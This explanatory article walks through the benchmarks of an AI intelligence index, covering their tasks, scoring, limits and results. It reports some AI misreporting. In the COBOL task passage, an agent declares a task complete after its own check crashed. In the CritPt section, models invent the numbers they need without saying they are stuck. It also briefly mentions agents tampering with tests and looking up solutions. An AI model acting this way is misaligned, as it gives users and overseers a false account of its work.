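The system picks one of the three judges for each comparison, so the other two can't overrule a bad decision, but no single judge determines the whole ranking. The current judges are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, one from each of the three companies that tied in January. If each judge slightly favours its own maker's models, those three companies gain about equally over all the others.

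Any such disadvantage can't be very large. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the November leaderboard with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied on this test. Tasks that contain audio or video are an exception to the rotation and always go to Gemini, because it can process those files directly.

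The September revision also changed the statistical method to Crowd-BT, which extends the Bradley–Terry model with an estimate of how reliable the judges are. Artificial Analysis derived this estimate from its past comparisons. The ratings shifted, but the company reports that the order of the models stayed largely the same.

The most useful change for a general reader was placing human experts on the scale, at 1,000, so that the ratings could show whether models had overtaken them. Version 1 ratings only compared models with each other, so a model could have led the table while doing worse work than any competent professional. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 started version 2 at 1,531, Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,638 and Claude Fable 5 at 1,818.

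Taken literally, those numbers mean that GPT-5.5 would be expected to beat a human expert 96% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 99% of the time. The figures depend partly on extrapolation, since a system that mostly pairs models of similar strength will seldom compare the best ones with anything rated 1,000. They also depend on how the AI judges rate human work. The judges may prefer a model's longer, more polished spreadsheet to an expert's plain but usable one, even if a manager would have chosen the expert's.

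### What 70.9% meant

OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.2 was much lower. According to VentureBeat's article on version 4.0, OpenAI reported that the model beat or tied with professionals on 70.9% of GDPval tasks. Even if every tie counts as a win, that corresponds to a lead of 155 Elo points over the professionals, compared with GPT-5.5's lead of 531 on the version 2 scale.

Some of the difference must be progress. GPT-5.4 was already 205 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on the March leaderboard, after three months. But that leaves a sizeable part of the difference unexplained, and I suspect the AI judges are harder on human work than human experts are. Experts could test this by regrading a sample of the same comparisons.

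The 70.9% was a large improvement on the 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1, but it measures performance on a particular kind of work. GDPval requests contain everything the worker needs to know, and the model gets one attempt with no chance to ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues list these limits. They also left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge of a workplace, proprietary software or talking to other people.

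To test one of these limits, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out hints such as where in the files to find a number. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models also did best on tasks that take a person under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. So a high score on short tasks with complete instructions probably overstates how well a model would do in an ordinary office, where workers often have to find out what their boss wants.

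The test also has only five public tasks for each profession, too few to represent the whole job. Together, the 220 public tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 job duties that the paper counts in O*NET, the US labour department's database of occupations.

The win rate also doesn't translate directly into saved time. Someone has to read the model's work before using it, and the paper found that this took 109 minutes on average, compared with 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. If the model's work is good enough with probability w, and the expert otherwise starts again, the average time is:

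Time = 109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes

With w at 70.9%, that comes to about 227 minutes. The expert is 1.8 times as fast as without the model, if we ignore the few minutes the model takes. For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, the paper reports a calculated speed-up of only 1.12 times. An expert who could correct the model's draft instead of starting again would save more time.

The calculation leaves out the harm from serious mistakes, one of which could outweigh the time saved on many slide decks. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict was that its work was usable but worse than the human's. About 3% of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that using the work would have caused real harm, for example through a wrong diagnosis.

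Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA from the index in October 2026 with version 5.0, but still runs it separately. The company gave no reason in the version history, but one likely reason is that the tasks are public, so developers can practise on them. Artificial Analysis had been moving towards private tests, and reported in September that these made up 45% of version 4.3, up from 40% in the previous version. AA-Briefcase, which stayed in the index, tests similar office work with private tasks and much larger collections of files.

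### τ²-Bench Telecom

The other agent test, *τ²-Bench*, didn't need a judge's opinion. Barres and Dong (2025), who work at the customer-service AI company Sierra, observed that earlier tests of customer support gave tools only to the AI agent, while the customer just answered questions. On a real support line, the customer often has to do part of the work, such as restarting a phone, because the agent can't do it for them. *τ²-Bench* therefore gave both sides tools that act on the same simulated world. The technical term for this setup is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which two parties act in turn and neither sees everything.

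A program generates the tasks by combining small faults, so the difficulty can be controlled and the correct outcome is always known. It produced 2,285 telecom tasks about phone service, mobile data or picture messages, and the test uses 114 of them. Another language model plays the customer.

Take a simplified example. A customer abroad has no mobile data, for two reasons. The phone company's records don't allow roaming on the line, and the customer has switched off data roaming on the phone. A successful conversation could go like this:

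1. The agent asks for the phone number, looks up the account and sees that roaming is disabled.
2. It checks the company's policy and enables roaming with one of its own tools.
3. It can't see the phone, so it asks the customer to check the settings. The simulated customer uses a tool to do this and reports that data roaming is off.
4. The agent explains how to switch it on, and the customer does so.
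5. The customer tests the connection, and it works.

The program then checks the final state of the line. If the agent had stopped after the second step and told the customer that everything was fixed, it would have scored zero, even though it had done half the work. Politeness doesn't affect the score, so a curt agent that got the data working would pass.

Barres and Dong also ran a version without a customer, in which the agent controlled everything itself, and models did significantly better. Much of the difficulty in the normal version therefore comes from guiding the customer through the repair, a skill GDPval-AA doesn't test.

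Artificial Analysis limited each attempt at a task to 100 steps. It chose Qwen3 235B, an open-weights model, to play the customer, partly because the model would stay available in the same form. The other agent test used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, so nobody could repeat the January comparisons exactly after Google withdrew that model.

The simulated customer can still make mistakes, such as misreading an instruction, and these count against the agent. Barres and Dong reduced this risk by tying the customer's behaviour to its tools and to what it can observe on the phone. Scores can still depend on which model plays the customer. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training smaller models, used Claude Opus 4.6 as the customer, allowed 300 steps and averaged the telecom result with results from shop and airline tasks. Its τ²-Bench scores therefore can't be compared with those in the index.

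### The move to banking

τ²-Bench Telecom left the index in June 2026, after about nine months. Artificial Analysis wanted harder and more realistic tasks that would separate the best models better. It chose τ³-Banking, also from Sierra, in which the agent works for a financial company.

The main difficulty there is finding the rules. The agent must search about 700 linked policy documents, roughly 195,000 tokens in total, for the ones that apply to the customer's problem. Some of the tools it needs appear only in those documents. For example, a customer who disputes a card payment might be entitled to a temporary refund, and the agent must find the conditions, check them and carry out the steps in the right order. As in the telecom test, the score depends on what has changed in the company's database by the end. The agent attempts each of the 97 tasks five times.

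τ³-Banking lasted only until September. Artificial Analysis replaced it in version 4.3 with AutomationBench-AA, a private set of 657 tasks in simulated business software such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A program again checks the result, and an agent that does something forbidden along the way gets zero for the whole task. With that change, the index no longer included a conversation with a customer.

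## The coding tests: terminal tasks and scientific programs

The Coding category contained two tests. In Terminal-Bench Hard, a model works at the command line of a Linux computer until it marks the task as finished. In SciCode, it writes individual functions for scientific programs but cannot run them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview probably led Claude Opus 4.5 by less than one index point on the two tests combined.

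### How a terminal task works

Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute built Terminal-Bench with volunteers and released it in 2025. Each task is a folder containing an instruction, a self-contained virtual computer and a test script, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page. The instruction gives the goal, and the model has to work out the steps.

Artificial Analysis ran every model in the same harness, Terminus 2, which gives the model only a terminal window. At each step the model reads the screen, plans and types one or more commands. The Terminal-Bench developers kept the original Terminus this simple so that it wouldn't favour any company's model. Terminus can still be awkward to use. In one early run, GPT-4.1 was asked to build a Linux kernel but gave up after opening a text editor meant for humans, which it couldn't operate properly.

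The 44 tasks vary widely. A model has to break an old cipher in one, install Windows XP in another and play the text adventure Zork in a third. Artificial Analysis removed a few of the original tasks for version 4.0 because they had problems with external dependencies. A task might, for example, need a software package from a server that no longer offers it. Every model then fails, which lowers all the scores without helping to distinguish between the models.

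### Modernising a COBOL program

In one of the 44 tasks, the model has to rewrite a COBOL program in Python so that it produces identical data files. The program keeps records of books and their owners. Each record has a fixed layout, with the book's ID in the first four bytes and the owner's in bytes 24 to 27. If book B007 passes from U001 to U002, the program must write "U002" at byte 24 and leave everything else unchanged.

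*CLI-Universe* (2026), a paper on generating tasks for terminal agents, describes a failed attempt that took 20 turns:

1. The agent spent eight turns reading the COBOL code and working out the record layout.
2. It wrote a Python version that put the new owner at byte 0, over the book's ID.
3. It rewrote the program four more times and kept the mistake each time.
4. It wrote a script to compare its files with the correct ones, but the script crashed because of an undefined variable.
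5. It noticed the typo, didn't rerun the comparison and declared the task complete.

A working comparison would have exposed the error immediately. Terminal-Bench gives credit only if the work passes every test, so this agent scored zero for the attempt.

The task is no longer considered difficult. Terminal-Bench 2.0 also includes it and labels it "easy", according to *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026).

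### The limits on steps and tokens

Each of a model's three attempts at a task ended after 100 steps, two hours or one million input tokens, whichever came first. The token limit was stricter than it sounds. If the harness sends the whole transcript back to the model at each step, and each step adds t tokens, the total input after n steps is roughly:

Total input = t × n(n + 1) / 2

For 100 steps, that is 5,050 × t, so a model could use all its steps only if it added no more than about 200 tokens per step. At 500 tokens per step, it would run out of tokens after 62 steps. The COBOL attempt was short enough to avoid this, since an agent that takes 20 steps can add more than 4,700 tokens per step.

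Artificial Analysis reported that the limits mostly stopped models that were stuck in a loop, and that it saw no consistent effect on performance. That is plausible for January's models, but the token and step limits can affect some companies' models more than others. On a later version of the test, Terminal-Bench found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 used more tokens and took fewer actions than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, so a token limit would tend to hurt the Claude models and a step limit would tend to hurt the GPT models. Artificial Analysis removed the token limit in June 2026 and raised the step limit to 250.

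The choice of harness may have mattered more. On Terminal-Bench's May leaderboard for version 2.1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% in Terminus 2 and 66.3% in Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Opus 4.7 did better in Anthropic's Claude Code, with 69.7%, than in Terminus 2, with 66.1%. If Terminal-Bench Hard made up half of the Coding category, an eight-point difference would have changed the index by a full point, which was the gap between Claude and Gemini in January. I wouldn't rely on this too much, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well in both harnesses.

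### SciCode

SciCode has 288 subproblems, which scientists made by splitting 80 research problems into steps. Epoch AI lists physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology and materials science among its subjects. Here is a made-up problem of the same kind. A researcher wants the total energy of a box of argon atoms, which takes three functions:

1. The first calculates the distance between two atoms.
2. The second turns that distance into an energy.
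3. The third adds up the energies of all the pairs.

For the second step, the model would receive a description and the code of the first step, the header of the function it has to write, and a list of the software libraries it may use. Artificial Analysis also includes background notes written by scientists. In this case they would give the formula:

V(r) = 4ε × ((σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶)

Here r is the distance, and ε and σ are constants for argon. The model replies with only the new function. A program then runs the function on test cases with known answers. At r = σ, the energy should be 0, and at r = 2^(1/6) × σ, it should be −ε. A model that swapped the two exponents would pass the first check but fail the second, because its function would return +ε.

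The notes supply the science, so the test mainly measures whether a model can turn a formula into working code. The scoring is also more lenient than in Terminal-Bench because Artificial Analysis counts each subproblem separately. Two correct functions out of three earn two thirds of the credit.

### Correct code that ran out of time

Until September 2026, Artificial Analysis stopped any SciCode program still running after 60 seconds and marked it failed, even if it would have produced the right answer.

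The third argon function shows how this could happen. A box of 10,000 atoms has about 50 million pairs. A simple Python loop that handles half a million pairs a second needs 100 seconds, while a version using a fast numerical library might need a few. Both are correct, and a scientist who runs the calculation once would hardly care which one they used.

Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds, isolated the programs from each other while they ran, and regraded the results. The isolation could also affect the results, since sharing a machine may slow a program down.

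The fault lowered scores but probably didn't change the order of the three leaders. If SciCode counted for 12.5% of the index, a one-point shift in the gap between two models would mean the time limit had rejected about 23 more correct subproblem solutions from one than from the other. For that to happen, one model would have had to write much slower code than its rivals.

### The three leaders

The best guide to the January scores is Artificial Analysis' Coding Index from December, which averaged Terminal-Bench Hard, SciCode and LiveCodeBench. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview tied for first with 62, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 60, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*.

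Version 4.0 dropped LiveCodeBench. If all three models scored 90% on it, which is a guess, GPT-5.2 and Gemini averaged 48% on the two remaining tests and Claude averaged 45%. That three-point lead in the coding category would be worth 0.75 index points. If Claude instead scored six points below the others on LiveCodeBench, all three averaged the same on the two remaining tests.

A June ranking, Meo Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026), is roughly consistent with this. It lists "GPT-5.2 Chat" at 47.0%, though that label may refer to a different variant or setting from the one that scored 50 on the index.

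Claude's position is a little surprising given its success on SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of repairs to existing software. But neither of the index's coding tests concentrated on such repairs, though two of the 44 terminal tasks came from SWE-Bench.

### Public tasks and public answers

Anyone can download the Terminal-Bench tasks along with their solutions, so contamination is a risk. Papers such as *CLI-Universe* also aim to generate similar tasks automatically for models to practise on.

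It's hard to say how many points this exposure was worth in January, but it continued for a long time. At least 13 of the 44 tasks were also in version 2.0, judging by the task lists in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) and *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*. Their successors were in the index until September.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 4.0

Terminal-Bench Hard was already somewhat dated when version 4.0 of the index came out. According to Terminal-Bench's *News* page, the developers had released Terminal-Bench 2.0 on 7 November 2025, calling it harder and better verified. Artificial Analysis kept the older tasks until June, then moved to version 2.1, which has the same 89 tasks as 2.0 but with corrected instructions and environments.

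| Test | In the index | Tasks | Harness | Step limit | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Until June 2026 | 44 | Terminus 2 | 100 | 65.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | June – September 2026 | 89 | Terminus 2 | 250 | 91.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Since September 2026 | 66 | mini-swe-agent | 500 | 67.2% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

The scores come from three Artificial Analysis pages, *Terminal-Bench Hard Benchmark*, *Terminal-Bench 2.1* and *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. They are not all from the same date, and the company kept testing some new models on the old versions.

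Version 2.1 measured the same skills more fairly, because its corrections removed failures caused by the test environment, but it was easier than Terminal-Bench Hard. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58.3% on Terminal-Bench Hard in the June ranking and 74.6% on version 2.1 in Terminal-Bench's own runs, both in Terminus 2. Version 2.1's 89 tasks included easier ones, and its looser limits may also have raised scores. Within about three months, it was close to saturated.

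Its successor, version 3.0, was much harder and broader. Models had to produce CAD files, chip designs, musical scores and formal proofs as well as ordinary software. Claude Fable 5's score fell from 83.8% on version 2.1 to 33.8%, and its lead over Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. Version 3.0 also moved the tests to a separate virtual computer, which makes it harder for an agent to pass by tampering with them. Agents had internet access but were told not to look for solutions, and the developers found this instruction surprisingly effective.

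Artificial Analysis skipped Terminal-Bench 3.0 and adopted 4.0, which has most of the same tasks. Its developers removed eight of the 74 tasks, including two that had public solutions and two that the latest models always solved, and repaired 19 others. They set the time limit by giving models far more time than they needed and then finding a limit that didn't affect the scores. They chose eight hours, four times what Artificial Analysis had allowed for Terminal-Bench Hard.

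GPT-6 Astra led with 59.1% when version 4.0 joined the index. By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was first with 67.2%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. First and third are separated by only six attempts out of 198. Still, first place is a striking result for Kimi, which was 12 points behind the leader on the overall index in October.

### FrontierCode 2.0

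Artificial Analysis dropped SciCode from the index in October and added FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition. The new test measures whether the maintainers of a real open-source project would accept a model's change to their code.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers review changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. The changes were written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. This shows that a test score alone can overstate how useful a model is. It doesn't show that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, because they had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would.

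*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described the first version as a move from correctness to quality. Suppose a model fixes a date error in a library but renames a function that thousands of other programs use. The date tests would pass and the model would get full marks on a test like SciCode, but a maintainer would refuse the change because it breaks those programs.

FrontierCode combines hidden tests with a list of criteria, some of which are "blocking". A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score across all the criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, the maintainers wrote that version's criteria, which cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's own conventions. An attempt also scores zero if a scanner finds that the agent looked up the solution.

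The 132 tasks are private, which addresses the main weakness of the older coding tests but prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for errors. Grading against the criteria also requires an LLM judge again, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at launch, 46%, while GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each scored 42%. The best open-weights model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%.

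## The science tests: physics research, expert questions and graduate questions

The three tests in the Scientific Reasoning category differed greatly in difficulty. On CritPt, a set of physics research problems, the best model in January failed almost nine times out of ten. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice test, leading models had little room to improve. Humanity's Last Exam covered far more subjects than either, but experts disputed so many of its official answers that its makers later released a cleaned version.

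### CritPt: problems from working physicists

CritPt (pronounced "critical point") stands for "Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test". *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 50 physicists at over 30 institutions wrote the test, led by Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois. The physicists ranged from doctoral students to professors, and each wrote problems based on their own research. Each problem took more than 40 hours of expert work on average.

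The test has 71 problems, called challenges. One is public, along with its solution, and the other 70 count towards the score. About a third involve condensed matter physics, which studies materials such as semiconductors and magnets. Others deal with the growth of cell populations, jets of matter moving at nearly the speed of light, or the search for dark matter with a gravitational-wave detector.

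The authors compare the problems to warm-up exercises that a supervisor might give a new graduate student. These involve changing the conditions of a published result, applying a known method to a new system, or working out a step that a paper skipped. The physics needed to solve them is public, but the answers aren't on the web.

Guessing is a risk in physics because many results come out as 0, ½ or π, so a model could sometimes guess the right answer without doing the derivation. The problems therefore require answers that depend on the details of a particular system, such as a number to several decimal places, a large integer or a long formula. When a yes-or-no question is unavoidable, the problem includes several, and a model gets credit only if all its answers are right. Random guesses on five such questions would all be right once in 32 tries on average.

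### The published example

The public problem is about quantum computers, whose basic units, called qubits, are prone to errors. An error-detecting code spreads two qubits of information over four physical qubits, which lets the user detect many errors and discard the affected runs. The solver must calculate how accurate the remaining runs are if each two-qubit operation, or gate, goes wrong with probability p. A faulty gate produces one of 15 equally likely errors.

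The authors also split each problem into smaller questions, called checkpoints. Two of the checkpoints for this problem use a simple circuit and can be solved by hand:

1. **Accuracy without error detection.** The circuit has two gates, each acting on its own pair of qubits. Three of the 15 possible errors happen to leave the pair's state unchanged, so a gate does damage with probability 12p/15. Both pairs are intact with probability (1 − 12p/15)².
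2. **Accuracy with error detection.** The 12 harmful errors fall into three types, each with probability 4p/15. The code detects the damage unless both pairs suffer the same type, which happens with probability 3 × (4p/15)² = 16p²/75. The share of runs that pass the check is 1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the error rate among the runs that the user keeps.

If gates fail 1% of the time, the accuracy is 98.4% without error detection and 99.998% with it.

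The full problem uses a circuit with five gates and an extra qubit, and errors from early gates spread through the later ones. Its official answer is:

F = 1 − (16p²/25 − 128p³/125 + 2048p⁴/3375 − 32768p⁵/253125) / (1 − 68p/15 + 704p²/75 − 32768p³/3375 + 253952p⁴/50625 − 262144p⁵/253125)

Nobody would guess the answer, 253952/50625. Each of the five gates can either work or fail in one of 15 ways, which makes 16⁵, or about a million, combinations. A short program can go through them all, but counting them by hand is impractical without clever shortcuts.

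GPT-5 solved both checkpoints above in all five attempts, but it never solved the full problem without tools. When Zhu and colleagues let it run code, it succeeded four times out of five. The physicist who reviewed the answers found that models without code tools made up the numbers they needed and never indicated that they were stuck.

### How the server checks an answer

In the original version of the test, the model first solves the problem in ordinary text. A second request then asks it to copy its final answer into a short Python template. The grading server runs the completed template and compares the result with the official answer, in a way that depends on the type of answer:

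- A number has to fall within a tolerance set by the expert who wrote the problem. Where an exact value exists, the default is agreement to 12 significant digits.
- For a formula, the server uses algebra software to test whether the two expressions are equivalent. A rearranged version of the formula above would also get full credit.
- If the answer is a Python function, the server runs it on inputs with known results.

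On CritPt, an answer with several parts earns nothing unless every part is right, and the derivation doesn't count. A model that gets each of three steps right half the time will therefore solve the whole problem only one time in eight. Without tools, GPT-5 answered 15.3% of the checkpoints correctly but only 5.7% of the full problems, so a model with a low CritPt score may still be useful for smaller parts of a calculation.

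The authors keep the 70 official answers private. They say the server accepts only complete sets of 70 answers, returns a single overall score and allows ten submissions per account per day. A developer could still change one answer at a time and watch the overall score, but this would be slow. Artificial Analysis supports the server, and labs must now apply to the company for access.

### The January scores and the mistaken 0%

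GPT-5.2 had the highest score in January, 11.6%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4.6%. These scores equal about eight, six and three problems out of 70, and several other models solved none. The low scores lowered the models' overall index scores but left later models plenty of room to improve.

Each model attempted each of the 70 problems five times, for a total of 350 attempts. Gemini's score corresponds to 32 correct attempts and Claude's to 16. GPT-5.2's score of 11.6% doesn't match any whole number of correct attempts out of 350, so a few of its attempts may be missing from the calculation. It led Gemini by about nine correct attempts. Several of those could have been on the same problem, so a different set of problems could easily have reversed the order of the top two.

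In December, GPT-5.2 was listed with a CritPt score of 0%, and some writers accepted the score as accurate. AristoAiStack's *GPT-5.2 Solved a 15-Year Physics Mystery* (2026) contrasted it with a new formula for how gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, scatter. OpenAI had credited the formula to GPT-5.2 Pro, a separate version, but the article treated the two as the same model.

The 0% was almost certainly a technical failure. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.1, the previous model, scored 4.9% in the first independent results, and a model that succeeds in more than a tenth of its attempts wouldn't fail 350 times in a row. The cause is unclear. At the highest reasoning effort, the requests may have timed out before the model finished, or the model may have filled in the template in a form that the server couldn't read. Either fault would have produced a zero even if the physics was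 correct.

### From 12% to 72% in ten months

Scores rose quickly after January, but the most impressive one comes from a different version of the test:

| Date | Model | Score | Version | Could run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 5.7% | Original, 70 problems | No |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 11.6% | Original, 70 problems | No |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 18% | Original, 70 problems | No |
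| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (high) | 72% | v2, 40 problems | Yes |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh) | 35.7% | Original, 70 problems | No |

The fairest comparison is between January and November, because Artificial Analysis still runs the original test without tools. The best score under those conditions roughly tripled in those ten months, and Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 first.

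In CritPt v2, which joined the index in October, models now work in the Stirrup harness, where they have up to 50 turns and can run Python but can't access the internet. The authors and other physicists also corrected mistakes in the problems and filled in missing information. If the original wording left out a condition, even a perfect physicist might not have arrived at the official answer.

The index counts only 40 of the 70 problems in v2. Artificial Analysis left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, which makes scores lower. For a model that solves all 30 of those, the conversion is:

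Score on the 40 problems = (70 × score on all problems − 30) / 40

A score of 72% on the harder problems would correspond to 84% on the full set. By the same formula, a one-point gap between two such models on the full set becomes 1.75 points in the index version. In November, Artificial Analysis changed the grading again to make it more robust and regraded every model, so GPT-6 Astra's 72%, from October, isn't strictly comparable even with later v2 scores.

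The code tool and the corrected problems probably explain most of the jump. GPT-6 Astra was in the index when it still used the original test, and only Claude Fable 5.2 has scored above 32.9% on that test. GPT-6 Astra therefore scored at most about 33% on the original test, compared with 72% on the harder part of the new one. In the 2025 experiments, the code tool alone raised GPT-5's score from 5.7% to 10.6%, and adding web search raised it only to 12.6%.

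The January scores measured how well a model could do long calculations in text alone. In October, models could run code, which is reasonable since physicists do too, so those scores measured something closer to how a researcher would use a model.

Version 5.0 of the index paired CritPt v2 with Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 command-line research tasks from fields such as biology and earth science. Artificial Analysis reported a top score of 63% for GPT-6 Astra, while most of the open-weights models it tested scored below 10%.

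### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the AI data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam because older tests were becoming saturated. The exam has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions. One question asks for a translation of Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and another asks how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports, according to the University of Sydney (2026).

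The organisers offered prizes worth $500,000. According to Scale Labs, the terms were $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors whose questions were accepted could also become co-authors of the paper.

The organisers tried the questions on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and selected those the models got wrong. Scale AI reports that 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers and 3,000 made it into the first public release. A 2025 revision cut the total to 2,500.

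This selection makes the test unfair to the models used to choose the questions. A question could get in because GPT-4o answered it wrong by chance, even though a model of similar ability would have answered it correctly. For this reason, Artificial Analysis discourages comparing those models with newer ones. The three January leaders all came later, so comparisons among them aren't affected.

Artificial Analysis used only the 2,158 questions without images, so that models that can't process images weren't at a disadvantage. Each model had to give an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence level from 0% to 100%. Only the final answer counted towards the index.

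The language model that grades the exam has instructions not to solve the problem itself or argue for any answer other than the official one. This makes the grading more consistent, but if the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point.

### The disputed answers

This may have happened fairly often. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, reviewed the chemistry and biology questions using human experts and AI tools. It concluded that published research contradicts the answers to about 29% of them, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the rules didn't require them to check the answer fully.

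The exam's makers checked it themselves and estimated an error rate of 18%, or 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an error. A paper that contradicts an official answer may itself be wrong, and specialists often disagree about obscure questions like many of those in the exam. Even the lowest estimate is high for an exam. The estimates cover only some subjects, so they may not apply to others, such as mathematics.

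The organisers kept only questions that the models got wrong, which probably made the problem worse. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have wrong official answers. If the models answer 90% of the other 950 correctly, 95 sound questions remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones remain too, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 34%, and human reviewers then have a few minutes per question to find the mistakes.

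*HLE-Verified* (2026), the Chinese company Alibaba's checked and revised version of the exam, distinguishes between errors in the question, the official answer and the worked solution. For example, a chemistry question that leaves out the temperature may have no single right answer, and an official answer may be incomplete. A mistake in the worked solution matters less for the index, because the grading uses only the final answer.

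Wrong answers in the key mostly lower every model's score by a similar amount, so they distort the scores more than the ranking. If 18% of the official answers were wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 82%. The errors can also reward memorisation, because the questions and answers are public. A model that had memorised the key during training would get credit for the key's wrong answers and could outscore a model that worked out the correct ones.

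### HLE-Diamond

In October 2026, the index replaced the exam with HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version that its makers cleaned with help from researchers in the relevant fields. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%.

The top two models, Claude and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 78% on the reasoning questions. Claude's lead came entirely from the knowledge questions, which test recall of obscure facts. It scored 58% on these, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra.

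Of the new version's 1,000 questions, 272 include images. A model that can't process images receives only the text of those questions but is still scored on all 1,000. Such a model could lose up to 27 percentage points on the test, or 2.7 points on the index, where the test has a weight of 10%. It would have lost nothing under the old rules. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable because of this change and the cleaner questions.

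Artificial Analysis also moved the test from the science category to the General category. That makes sense for an exam that includes Biblical Hebrew.

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions meant to be too hard for a clever outsider to answer with a search engine. Two experts in the field tried each question, as did skilled people from other fields, who could use the web. The full set has 448 questions, and the Diamond subset contains the 198 that both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

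Each GPQA Diamond question has four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%. A model that knew half of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 62.5%. Guessing doesn't raise CritPt scores in this way, which is one reason scores on the two tests differ so much.

Many descriptions of GPQA Diamond give scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for non-experts. The 65% probably comes from the larger GPQA set, because Diamond includes only questions that both experts got right. Claims that models beat PhD experts on Diamond by 25 points or more therefore exaggerate the gap.

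*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gave the three leaders' scores on CritPt but not on GPQA Diamond or Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI reported about 93% on GPQA Diamond for GPT-5.2 Pro, but that isn't the version that led the index in January, and OpenAI may have used different test conditions from Artificial Analysis. Still, the score shows that models had little room left to improve on GPQA Diamond.

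The top score later reached 94.3%, according to LabIndex, a website that tracks AI benchmarks. LabIndex also cites an Epoch AI estimate that 5–10% of the questions are invalid, which puts the practical maximum at around 95%. The test has 198 questions, so a score of 94.3% is one or two questions short of that maximum.

LabIndex gives GPQA Diamond's weight in version 4.0 as 6.25%, a figure missing from Artificial Analysis's version history. At that weight, the test added nearly six points to every leading model's score but accounted for very little of the difference between their scores.

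Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond in September 2026 with version 4.2. It gave no reason in the version history, but saturation is the obvious one. GPQA Diamond stayed in the index eight months longer than MMLU-Pro, even though its leading scores were at least as high.

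## The general tests: knowledge without guessing, long documents and instructions

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, made up half of the General category. The other half consisted of AA-LCR, in which a model combines facts from several long documents, and IFBench, in which it follows exact instructions. The three leaders' scores on AA-Omniscience differed widely. GPT-5.2, which ranked first on the overall index, answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro Preview or Claude Opus 4.5 and had the lowest score of the three.

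### How Artificial Analysis wrote the questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics. The topics belong to six domains that together account for 44% of US wages: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. All four authors work at Artificial Analysis.

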